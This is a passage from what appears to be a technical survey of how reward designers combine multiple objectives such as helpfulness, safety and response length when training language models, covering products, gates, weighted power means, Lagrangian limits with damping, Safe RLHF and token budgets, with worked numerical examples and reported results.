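Multiplying either score by a positive constant doesn't change how a product ranks the options, so the developer doesn't need to match the scales of the two scores. But the ranking does depend on where zero is on each scale. Adding 1 to both scores would make A and C worth 2 and B worth 1.96. If a reward model gives negative scores, an option that scores badly on both objectives can get a high product, because two negative numbers multiply to a positive one.

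A product can also give very different responses nearly the same reward. Complete instructions for a weapon have s = 0, and a curt refusal has h close to 0, so both earn a reward of about zero. If h counted only direct help, the model would earn hardly any more by refusing a prompt with no safe direct answer than by complying. Counting indirect help solves this, and it may matter as much to OpenAI's results as the multiplication does.

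#### What safe-completions achieved

Yuan and colleagues tested two versions of a smaller reasoning model, which differed only in their safety training, on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users. The version with safe-completion training was safer on dual-use prompts, where the user's purpose is unclear, and about as safe on the rest, though slightly less safe on malicious requests for help with illicit acts. On malicious prompts, its safe answers scored more than one point higher for helpfulness on a four-point scale, mainly because it offered alternatives instead of just refusing.

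Human reviewers, who were not shown OpenAI's policy, judged 90% of the new version's answers safe and 87% of the old version's. They found the new version more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the old one in 30%. GPT-5's unsafe answers were usually less harmful than those of o3, an earlier OpenAI model trained to refuse. On prompts about biological risks, graders rated 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe answers as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's. GPT-5 is also a stronger model than o3, so the controlled comparison is better evidence about the training method.

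Neither comparison tests multiplying h and s against adding them. The old version learned from refusals rather than a weighted sum of h and s, and the new version also used different example answers in the supervised stage before reinforcement learning.

#### Products against sums

Three other works did make that comparison on language models. *SAIL-RL* (2025) trained a model that reads images as well as text, and gave separate scores to its decision about whether to reason at length, its reasoning and its final answer. Multiplying the three scores gave better results than averaging them on all three tests reported: 49.4 against 46.1 on MathVision, 63.8 against 60.7 on LogicVista and 66.1 against 63.8 on MMMU. Averaging lets a model make up for poor reasoning with a correct answer.

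*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) rewarded responses for being both good and different from one another, and compared multiplying the two rewards with adding them. The product did better than the sum on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of chat quality, and about the same on two other tests. It was also appealing because it had no mixing weights to tune.

*Self-Harmony* (2025), which trains models on problems without an answer key, has the most closely matched comparison between a product and a weighted sum. It chose the sum's weights so that each part had the same influence as in the product. The model trained with the product learned slightly faster at first, but the two ended at a similar level on a set of maths problems. *Self-Harmony* still credits the multiplicative design for its performance, which this result hardly supports. A product is close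 to a weighted sum when its factors don't vary much, so some of the gains other papers report for products may come from comparing them with sums whose weights nobody had tuned. *SAIL-RL*, for example, compared its product with an average that gave its three scores equal weight.

### Gates

A gate uses one score to determine whether another counts. The best-known case in alignment is Llama 2, a chat model that Meta released in 2023 and trained with separate reward models for helpfulness and safety. Training used the safety score if Meta had marked the prompt as likely to draw an unsafe answer, or if the response's safety score was below 0.15. Otherwise it used the helpfulness score.

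For an ordinary prompt, only safety counts below the safety threshold, and only helpfulness counts above it. On a plot with helpfulness on the horizontal axis and safety on the vertical axis, the level curves are therefore horizontal below the threshold and vertical above it. A scores 0 because it is unsafe, C scores 0 because it is useless, and B scores highest, at 0.4. On a marked prompt only safety counts, so C scores highest.

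Switching between two scores can rank a response above one that is better on both, which no sum with positive weights would do. A response with helpfulness 0.05 and safety 0.14 falls below the 0.15 safety threshold, so its reward is its safety score, 0.14. Another with helpfulness 0.10 and safety 0.20 passes the threshold, so its reward is its helpfulness score, only 0.10. This problem is small if most responses that pass have helpfulness scores well above 0.15. A more common limitation is that further safety adds nothing to the reward once a response has passed.

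If every score is 0 or 1, a product also acts as a gate, so a response earns 1 only if it passes every check. *SAIL-RL* is a recent example, and one version of GDPO applies the same principle by rewarding brevity only when the answer is correct. But most responses may then earn nothing. If a response has a 30% chance of passing each of three independent checks, it has a 2.7% chance of passing all three. A group of eight responses then contains no success in about 80% of cases, and in those cases GRPO gets no training signal from the prompt. Llama 2's switch avoids this problem because it still gives less unsafe responses a higher reward than more unsafe ones.

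Turning scores into passes and failures also discards information. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* used a language model to judge responses against several criteria, then checked how often the total reward put a whole group of responses in the right order. On one dataset, averaging the judge's raw scores ordered 75% of groups correctly. Converting each score to pass or fail before averaging reduced this to 31%, largely because many responses tied and ties counted as mistakes. In training, however, *SAIL-RL* found that 0-or-1 scores gave clearer guidance than graded ones. It attributes this to judges that can't give consistent fine-grained scores, so the better choice probably depends on the judge.

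Clipping is a compromise between a sum and a gate. The method in *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* limits each criterion's score to the range between a typical low and a typical high for the current group, then averages the results. Differences within the range still count, but one extreme score cannot outweigh all the others. The method ranked responses better than the other methods tested, and it gave the best result on WritingBench, a test of writing, when used as a reward for GRPO.

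### Strict priority

Strict priority is the lexicographic preference described earlier, where the next objective matters only when models tie exactly on the ones before it. The rule ranks two models equally only if all their scores are equal, so its level sets are single points, not curves. It selects C if safety comes first and A if helpfulness comes first, and it never selects B.

No finite weights reproduce this ranking in general, because in a weighted sum a small enough loss of safety never outweighs a given gain in helpfulness. Often no weighted sum even has the same best model. In the earlier convex example, strict priority for L₁ selects x = 0, but any positive weight on L₂ moves the best x above zero.

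Finite weights can enforce a strict priority order when scores move in fixed steps, as in the earlier case of two objectives, but the weights needed grow quickly with the number of objectives. Suppose three objectives are scored from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01. If the lowest priority has weight 1, the middle one needs more than 100, say 101, and the highest then needs more than 10,200, so the top objective will dominate nearly every update.

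Noise is a bigger obstacle than the size of the weights. If a reward model's safety scores carry random errors of 0.02, two equally safe responses will almost never tie, and the errors will settle the comparison before helpfulness gets a chance. The obvious remedy is to treat scores within, say, 0.015 of each other as equal, but this can send preferences round in a circle:

| Response | Safety | Helpfulness |
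|---|---|---|
| X | 0.90 | 0.9 |
| Y | 0.91 | 0.6 |
| Z | 0.92 | 0.3 |

Response X beats Y and Y beats Z, because the responses in each pair count as equally safe and the first is more helpful. But Z beats X on safety, so no reward function can match all three comparisons. A fixed safety threshold avoids this cycle, which is one reason developers who want safety to come first often use one instead.

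### From the sum to the worst case

Several of these rules belong to one family. Xiong and Singh (2025), in *Projection Optimization*, combine positive rewards with a power mean:

(w₁r₁ᵖ + … + wₖrₖᵖ)^(1/p), with p ≤ 1

The weights add up to one. At p = 1 this is the weighted sum. As p approaches 0 it becomes the weighted product, and as p goes to −∞ it becomes the smallest reward. The level curves start as straight lines, bend into hyperbolas and end as corners. Here are the scores with equal weights, using the revised versions of A and C:

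| p | A (0.9, 0.2) | B (0.4, 0.4) | C (0.2, 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (sum) | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| 0 (product) | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.42 |
| −1 | 0.33 | 0.40 | 0.33 |
| −∞ (worst case) | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.20 |

B becomes the best response once p falls below about −0.2. The scores of A and C also show how deep a dent each rule can reach. If a response scores b on both goals and b is below A's score in that rule's row, the rule cannot select it with any weights. At p = −∞, A's score is 0.2, and a response that scored below 0.2 on both goals would be dominated anyway.

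At p = −∞, the power mean is the smallest reward, so the weights have no effect. To choose among the trade-offs, the developer has to rescale the rewards, as the Tchebycheff rule does by multiplying each shortfall by its weight. Xiong and Singh favour lower values of p because these values treat the objectives more evenly. This can work badly if one objective can hardly be improved. When p is very low, a tiny gain in the lowest score, such as humour, counts for more than a large gain in helpfulness.

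### One response at a time, or the average

For any rule that isn't a weighted sum, the best policy can depend on whether the developer applies the rule to each response or to the average rewards. Take the original A (1, 0), B (0.4, 0.4) and C (0, 1), and allow any mixture of them:

| Rule | Best policy if applied to each response | Best policy if applied to averages |
|---|---|---|
| Product | Always B | Half A, half C |
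| Tchebycheff, equal weights | Always B | Half A, half C |
| Gate at a safety of 0.15 | Always B | 85% A, 15% C |

If a policy gives A half the time and C half the time, the product of its average scores is 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25. This beats B's 0.16, even though A and C each have a product of zero. The result with the gate is more alarming, because a policy can give the completely unsafe response 85% of the time if it mixes in just enough C to raise average safety to 0.15.

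OpenAI's reward multiplies each response's safety and helpfulness scores, so a model can't get a high reward by giving unsafe answers to one user and useless answers to another.

Applying a rule to averages may have limited benefit. If the policy can represent any mixture, fixed weights can already select every compromise on the front, so the rule only saves the developer from finding those weights.

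Xiong and Singh's algorithm uses this connection. They start with a power mean of each response's rewards, but apply it instead to the average rewards, with the KL penalty subtracted from each. The user sets a minimum for the power mean, and the points that meet it form a convex target region. In each round, the algorithm finds the direction from the current averages to the nearest point in the region and solves an ordinary weighted-sum problem with that direction as the weight vector. This problem has the product-of-specialists solution described earlier, so a developer who already has a specialist for each objective can change the exponent p without training again.

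Lu and Jiang directly test the smooth Tchebycheff rule against a plain sum on language models. Their version also works on averages. At each update, it raises the logarithm of each objective's weight in proportion to the gap between the batch's average reward on that objective and the highest reward seen so far. It then normalises the weights and trains on the weighted sum.

With the smooth rule, Qwen2.5-1.5B ended with an accuracy of 0.44 on competition maths problems in a single run, against an average of 0.36 for plain sums. Accuracy still fell by at least 0.10 from its peak. The answers were three to four times as long as those from COVER, which reached 0.42, so the rule gave a different compromise but not clearly a better one. On Qwen3-1.7B, the rule avoided the interference that occurred under the plain sum.

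On IFEval, the test of following instructions, the rule failed badly:

| Objective | Plain sum | Smooth Tchebycheff |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.72 | 0.00 |
| Following instructions | 0.69 | 0.24 |
| Conciseness | 0.90 | 1.00 |

The model had collapsed to single-token answers. All three rewards have a maximum of 1, and the model's largest shortfall from that maximum was 1.00, compared with 0.31 for the model trained on the plain sum. The plain sum had produced the much better model even by the Tchebycheff rule, with the equal weights that Lu and Jiang used. The failure therefore came from training, not from the shape of the rule's level curves.

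The starting values may explain how this happened. Helpfulness, which here measures length up to 150 words, began at about 0.75 and instruction-following at about 0.50. Conciseness was judged against a running average, so roughly half the answers probably failed that standard early on. Helpfulness would then have had the smallest shortfall and lost weight just as answers began to shrink. Once every sampled answer was one token long, they all had the same helpfulness score, so even a very large weight on helpfulness could not have led the training algorithm to reinforce some answers over others.

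## Limits on some objectives instead of weights

Instead of giving every objective a weight, a developer can improve one objective and set a limit on each of the others. With two losses, the problem becomes

minimise L₂, subject to L₁ ≤ ε

where ε is the highest value of L₁ that the developer will accept. On the quarter circle, the limit L₁ ≤ 0.6 gives L₂ = 0.8, because the squares of the two losses add up to one. No weights select that point.

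With limits, a developer can select any Pareto-optimal model P, whatever the shape of the front. If ε equals P's L₁, then P meets the limit, so the model with the lowest L₂ within the limit has an L₂ no higher than P's. Its L₁ is no higher either, and since no model dominates P, this model must have the same losses as P. With more objectives, the developer sets limits on all but one and minimizes that one. As with the Tchebycheff rule, if several models tie for the minimum, the one selected may be only weakly Pareto optimal.

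### Choosing a limit

A limit is easier to interpret than a weight because it is in the objective's own units. Someone who knows nothing about the training can still judge whether 2,000 tokens per answer is too many. Degrave and Korshunova argue in a follow-up to their post on tuning that settings should be interpretable in this way, so that a developer can get the desired trade-off in one run instead of searching for it.

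A limit also caps an objective at the same value when the front moves. In the earlier convex example, harm under equal weights rose from 0.25 to 0.64 when the penalty for poor answers increased, which a limit of 0.25 would have prevented.

The drawback of a limit is that it doesn't show how much meeting it worsens the other objectives. With L₁ = x² and L₂ = (1 − x)², minimizing L₂ with L₁ limited to 0.01 gives x = 0.1, where a further small reduction in L₁ would raise L₂ by about nine times as much. At a limit of 0.0001, it would raise L₂ by about 99 times as much. A developer who picks a round number for the limit may therefore sacrifice far more on other objectives for the last bit of safety than anyone would have agreed to.

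A limit may be impossible for any model to meet. Suppose the lowest harm score any model can achieve is 0.08 and the developer asks for 0.05. The usual training method, described next, then puts more and more weight on reducing harm until helpfulness no longer affects training. A limit on harm alone can usually be met, since a model can refuse every request, but limits on harm and on needless refusals may be impossible to meet together.

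### A multiplier that adjusts itself

Developers usually turn the limit into a penalty whose size changes during training. They combine the losses into the Lagrangian

L₂ + λ(L₁ − ε)

where λ, the multiplier, is never negative. Training then repeats two steps:

1. Hold λ fixed and move the model's parameters to lower the Lagrangian.
2. Measure L₁ and update the multiplier: λ ← max(0, λ + η(L₁ − ε)).

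The multiplier rises while the model breaks the limit and falls while the model meets it with room to spare. If the multiplier settles, its final value is the rate at which the main objective would improve if the limit were loosened slightly. In the convex example, a limit of 0.25 gives λ = 1, and a limit of 0.01 gives λ = 9. A developer who records this value can see when a limit is holding back the main objective too much.

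For any fixed λ, the term −λε is the same for every model, so step 1 lowers L₂ + λL₁. That is a weighted sum with weights of 1 and λ, and it can't select an unsupported point. On the quarter circle with the limit L₁ ≤ 0.6, the best model is the end (1, 0) if λ is below 1 and the end (0, 1) if λ is above 1. Suppose training finds the best model before each update, and η is 0.5:

| Multiplier | Best model (L₁, L₂) | Limit | Change in multiplier |
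|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | (1, 0) | Broken | +0.2 |
| 0.95 | (1, 0) | Broken | +0.2 |
| 1.15 | (0, 1) | Met | −0.3 |
| 0.85 | (1, 0) | Broken | +0.2 |
| 1.05 | (0, 1) | Met | −0.3 |

The multiplier is then back at 0.75, and the cycle repeats forever. Over one cycle, L₁ averages 0.6 and L₂ averages 0.4. A mixture that uses the first end 60% of the time has the same losses, and its L₂ is half that of the point on the quarter circle. A developer who can mix models and cares only about averages should therefore keep the models at both ends. But developers normally release the last model of the run, which here is at one end or the other.

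In practice the parameters move only a little between updates, so the model swings along the front instead of jumping. Degrave and Korshunova observed this on their concave front. They explain that λ is still large when the model first satisfies the limit, so it keeps pushing L₁ down for many steps. By the time λ reaches zero, the model is well inside the limit. L₁ then starts to rise, and λ grows again only after L₁ exceeds the limit. They add that a researcher can make such a run look successful by choosing when to stop it.

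Two simpler methods also have problems. Some papers calculate the best λ in advance and hold it fixed, which failed to enforce the limit on the concave front. Another method lowers only L₁ until the model meets the limit, then lowers L₂. This works on either shape of front, but each step uses only one loss and may undo progress on the other. It also works poorly with random batches, because a model can break the limit on one batch while meeting it on average.

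### Damping

The cure that Degrave and Korshunova recommend comes from John Platt and Alan Barr, who published it in the late 1980s. When updating the parameters, the developer replaces λ with

λ + d(L₁ − ε)

where d is the damping. The multiplier itself follows the same rule as before. The added term reacts at once: it strengthens the penalty as soon as the model breaks the limit and weakens it as soon as the model is inside.

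This has the same effect on the parameters as adding (d/2)(L₁ − ε)² to the Lagrangian, so the training target is no longer a weighted sum. On the quarter circle, the point (0.6, 0.8) is where the gradients cancel for λ = 0.75. The second derivative of the damped target at that point, as θ changes, is

−1.25 + 0.64d

Without damping, it is negative, so the model moves away from the point. If d is greater than about 1.95, the point becomes a minimum and training can settle there.

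Degrave and Korshunova set d to 10, and their runs settled on both convex and concave fronts. Damping can affect whether training settles and where, although they write that it changes only how fast training finds a solution, not which one it finds. On the quarter circle, training never settles at the desired point if d is below 1.95. In their code, the combined multiplier can also become negative when the model is well inside the limit, which rewards the model for raising L₁. In the convex example with a limit of 2, the best model is x = 1, with losses of 1 and 0, but their code with d = 10 would settle at losses of about 1.97 and 0.16, which are both worse. Replacing a negative combined multiplier with zero fixes this.

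### Oscillation on a convex front

If a language model can produce any distribution over responses, its front for average rewards is convex. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (Li, Ju and Shroff, 2026) considers this case with a KL penalty. If some policy meets every limit with room to spare, then each limit has a fixed multiplier, and the best policy for the sum weighted by these multipliers is also the best policy within the limits. Limits therefore reach no trade-offs that weights can't, but the developer doesn't have to search for the weights.

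The multiplier can still fail to settle. Li and colleagues start with a very simple example, in which gradient steps change x to raise the product xy and change y to lower it. The solution is x = y = 0, but with step size α, each simultaneous update multiplies the distance from the solution by √(1 + α²), so the pair spirals outwards.

They then simulate a prompt with two responses. The first earns a reward of 1 and the second earns 0, but the policy may give the first at most 30% of the time. The reference model already gives it 30% of the time, so the best policy within the limit is the reference model itself, which corresponds to a multiplier of λ = 1. Plain updates never settled at this solution. The small KL coefficient, β = 0.05, makes the policy very sensitive to the multiplier: the best policy for λ = 0.9 gives the first response 76% of the time, and the best policy for λ = 1.1 gives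 it 5% of the time.

Li and colleagues stabilise training by predicting the next violation. If the model exceeded the limit by 0.3 at the previous step and by 0.1 at this one, they update the multiplier as if the violation were 2 × 0.1 − 0.3, or −0.1. The multiplier therefore starts to fall before the model meets the limit. Over many steps, these corrections add up to a term proportional to the current violation, so the method is close to Platt and Barr's damping.

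They tested this on Alpaca-7B, a small chat model, and deliberately used large step sizes to make the plain method unstable. The plain method ended with worse safety, while the predictive one met the limit and kept a competitive reward. The experiment shows that prediction helps when the multiplier is unstable, but it doesn't show how often developers with ordinary settings would need it.

### Safe RLHF

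*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) extended limits on objectives to the training of chat models. Annotators first checked each response against 14 categories of harm, then ranked the responses separately for helpfulness and for harmlessness. The separate questions were easier to answer, and annotators agreed with one another 69% of the time on helpfulness and 67% on safety, compared with 62% when they gave one overall preference.

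The team fitted a reward model to the helpfulness rankings and a cost model to the harmlessness rankings. They also trained the cost model to give harmful responses a positive score and harmless ones a negative score. They then maximised the average reward subject to a limit on the average cost, which was 0 in the first round and −3 in the next two.

Dai and colleagues adjusted the multiplier λ using a moving average of the cost. They divided the combined loss by 1 + λ, which makes the weights 1/(1 + λ) and λ/(1 + λ), so a large multiplier doesn't also enlarge the training steps. They updated the logarithm of λ, which keeps λ positive. Degrave and Korshunova consider this a bad idea, because λ should reach exactly zero when the limit doesn't matter. Updating the logarithm also makes a small multiplier slow to grow. With the settings of the later rounds, a multiplier of 0.01 would grow by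 only 0.04% per update if the average cost were one point over the limit.

Three rounds of training reduced Alpaca-7B's share of harmful responses from 53.08% to 2.45%, and human judges also found the final model more helpful. These gains did not come from limits alone, since the team also collected new preferences in every round and, from the second round on, added prompts that had provoked harmful answers.

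To compare limits with fixed weights, Dai and colleagues trained models on the reward minus ν times the cost, with ν set to 0.01, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10 or 100. GPT-4 compared each model with Alpaca-7B. When ν was 0.5 or less, or 5 or more, the models improved on one goal at the expense of the other. Setting ν to 1 or 2 gave better compromises, but those models still improved less than the one trained with Safe RLHF.

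Dai and colleagues attribute the result to the changing balance between the goals. But once the multiplier settles, Safe RLHF also trains on a weighted sum, and a run with that weight from the start would have the same target. A dent in the front isn't needed to explain the result, because either the best weight lay between the values they tried or changing the weight helped training find a better model.

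### Token budgets and other recent limits

The clearest recent results concern limits on response length. In *LACONIC*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained models to solve maths problems while keeping the average response within B tokens. After each batch, the multiplier rises if the average length exceeds B and falls if it doesn't.

The ordinary Lagrangian worked badly here. It charges for every token, so even a response well within the budget earns more by getting shorter. Early in training, responses collapsed to a few useless words. Liu and colleagues therefore charge each response only for its excess over the budget:

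reward − λ · max(0, (length − B)/B)

This penalty is not linear in length, so for a fixed λ the target is no longer a weighted sum of correctness and average length. With a budget of 1,500, it gave 48.3% accuracy and an average length of 2,119 tokens, while the ordinary version gave 47.4% and 3,281 tokens.

They also cap the multiplier at B/(M − B), where M is the maximum response length. Below that cap, a correct answer of any length earns more than a wrong one. With M = 4,000, the cap is 1 for a budget of 2,000 but only 1/3 for a budget of 1,000. The pressure to be brief is therefore weakest when the budget is tightest, and the model might not meet a very tight budget. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also caps the multiplier for its limit on harm. With a cap, the weight on a limit that can't be met becomes very large but doesn't grow forever.

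The main results are averages over four maths tests. The fixed-penalty row is for an earlier method whose length penalty has a constant coefficient:

| Model and training | Accuracy | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR-1.5B, before training | 51.1% | 5,176 |
| DeepScaleR-1.5B, GRPO | 48.4% | 3,484 |
| DeepScaleR-1.5B, fixed penalty | 47.2% | 3,277 |
| DeepScaleR-1.5B, budget of 2,000 | 50.3% | 2,462 |
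| DeepSeek-1.5B, before training | 46.7% | 9,940 |
| DeepSeek-1.5B, GRPO | 44.5% | 4,892 |
| DeepSeek-1.5B, fixed penalty | 43.6% | 4,382 |
| DeepSeek-1.5B, budget of 1,500 | 44.6% | 2,914 |

Training with the budget did better than training with the fixed penalty on both goals for both models, though the comparison includes only one setting of that penalty. It was also 19% faster than training with plain GRPO, because the model wrote less.

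Liu and colleagues then lowered the budget from 2,000 to 1,000 tokens without having to retune anything else, which is the main convenience of using a limit. DeepScaleR-1.5B's average length on the tests fell from 2,462 to 1,643 tokens, and its accuracy fell from 50.3% to 47.1%. But the test averages exceeded the budget by 23% to 64% at every budget they tried. A limit has a clear meaning only for the prompts on which the developer enforces it, and this one applied only to the training problems, where responses stopped at 4,000 tokens. The tests included some harder problems and allowed 32,000 tokens.

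*Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* (2026) sets limits on two objectives. A steering vector is a direction that developers add to a model's internal activity to change its behaviour, which can also make the model less safe. The paper adjusts the vector to restore safety while limiting how much of the intended effect is lost and how many harmless requests the model refuses. With fixed weights, the developer would have to tune two coefficients for every vector at every strength. Because the problem isn't convex, the method isn't guaranteed to meet the limits exactly, but the multipliers usually converged and the results came close.

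Limits on some objectives don't help the objectives without limits. When Lu and Jiang tried a Lagrangian method on the 1.5-billion-parameter base model, it preserved accuracy slightly better than their own method but did little for conciseness and clarity.

### Average harm and the harm in each response

Dai and colleagues originally wanted every response to every prompt to have a cost of zero or less. They replaced this with a limit on the average cost because reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee the safety of every possible response.

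When a limit applies to the average cost, very safe responses can offset harmful ones, as with a gate applied to averages. If 90% of a model's responses have a cost of −3 and the other 10% have a cost of 20, the average is −0.7, which meets a limit of zero.

A developer can prevent this by scoring each response 1 if it is harmful and 0 if not, and limiting the average score. A limit of 0.01 then means that at most 1% of responses are harmful, however safe the others are. But the harmful responses can still be concentrated in one topic. If 2% of prompts concern medicines, a model could give harmful answers to half of them and stay within the limit, so the developer may need a separate limit for each sensitive topic. The score also treats mild harm the same as catastrophic harm.

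Liu and colleagues limited the average response length because an olympiad problem needs more tokens than simple arithmetic. A fixed limit on every response would either cut off answers to hard problems or allow needlessly long answers to easy ones.

Some successors to Safe RLHF make the limit on harm stricter. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) argues that Safe RLHF gives no formal guarantee about how likely the trained model is to meet its limit, and proposes a method intended to provide one. According to *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026), a later method called RAD constrains the whole distribution of harm instead of its average.

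### When an unsafe success outranks a safe partial one

*Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* argues that some failures should never be traded off against other goals. Its agent learns to care for people with dementia by talking to a simulated patient, who may need to take a medicine or go to bed. A language model scores each conversation for progress on the task (0 to 8), the caregiver's manner (0 to 8) and the patient's state at the end (0 to 4). A separate check looks for serious safety violations, such as letting a patient take a second dose of a medicine.

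The paper's GRPO baseline adds the scores, along with smaller rewards for calming the patient at each turn, and subtracts 5 for a violation. If we ignore the smaller rewards, an unsafe conversation with perfect scores earns 8 + 8 + 4 − 5 = 15. A safe one that scores 5, 5 and 2 earns 12, so training favours the unsafe one.

The paper's objection to GDPO rests on a similar case, in which an unsafe conversation that scores 8 for progress could have a higher advantage than a safe one that scores 5. Whether it does depends on the other conversations in the group. If a share p of them all are unsafe, safe and unsafe conversations differ by 1/√(p(1 − p)) standard deviations on safety. This gap is smallest, at 2, when half are unsafe. The paper gives the variance of the progress score as about 4, so a three-point lead is about 1.5 standard deviations. Even then, the unsafe conversation would need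 a further lead of more than about 0.5 standard deviations from its other scores, which a successful conversation may well have.

The remedy is a veto, a kind of gate that gives any unsafe conversation an advantage of −16, regardless of its other scores. Safe conversations keep their advantages, which lie between −5 and 5. Adding only the veto to GDPO reduced violations from 7.6% to 2.8% of test conversations but lowered the quality of care from 0.74 to 0.72. In the full method, which also rewards each turn separately and uses ranks instead of standardised scores, the veto reduced violations from 6.8% to 2.1% and left quality at 0.82.

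A weighted sum could also have ranked every safe conversation above every unsafe one. The other advantages differ by at most 10, so subtracting more than 10 for a violation would be enough. With the veto, though, the developer doesn't have to recalculate the penalty after adding a reward. Neither version sets a limit on what the trained model will do, and about one test conversation in 50 still contained a serious violation.
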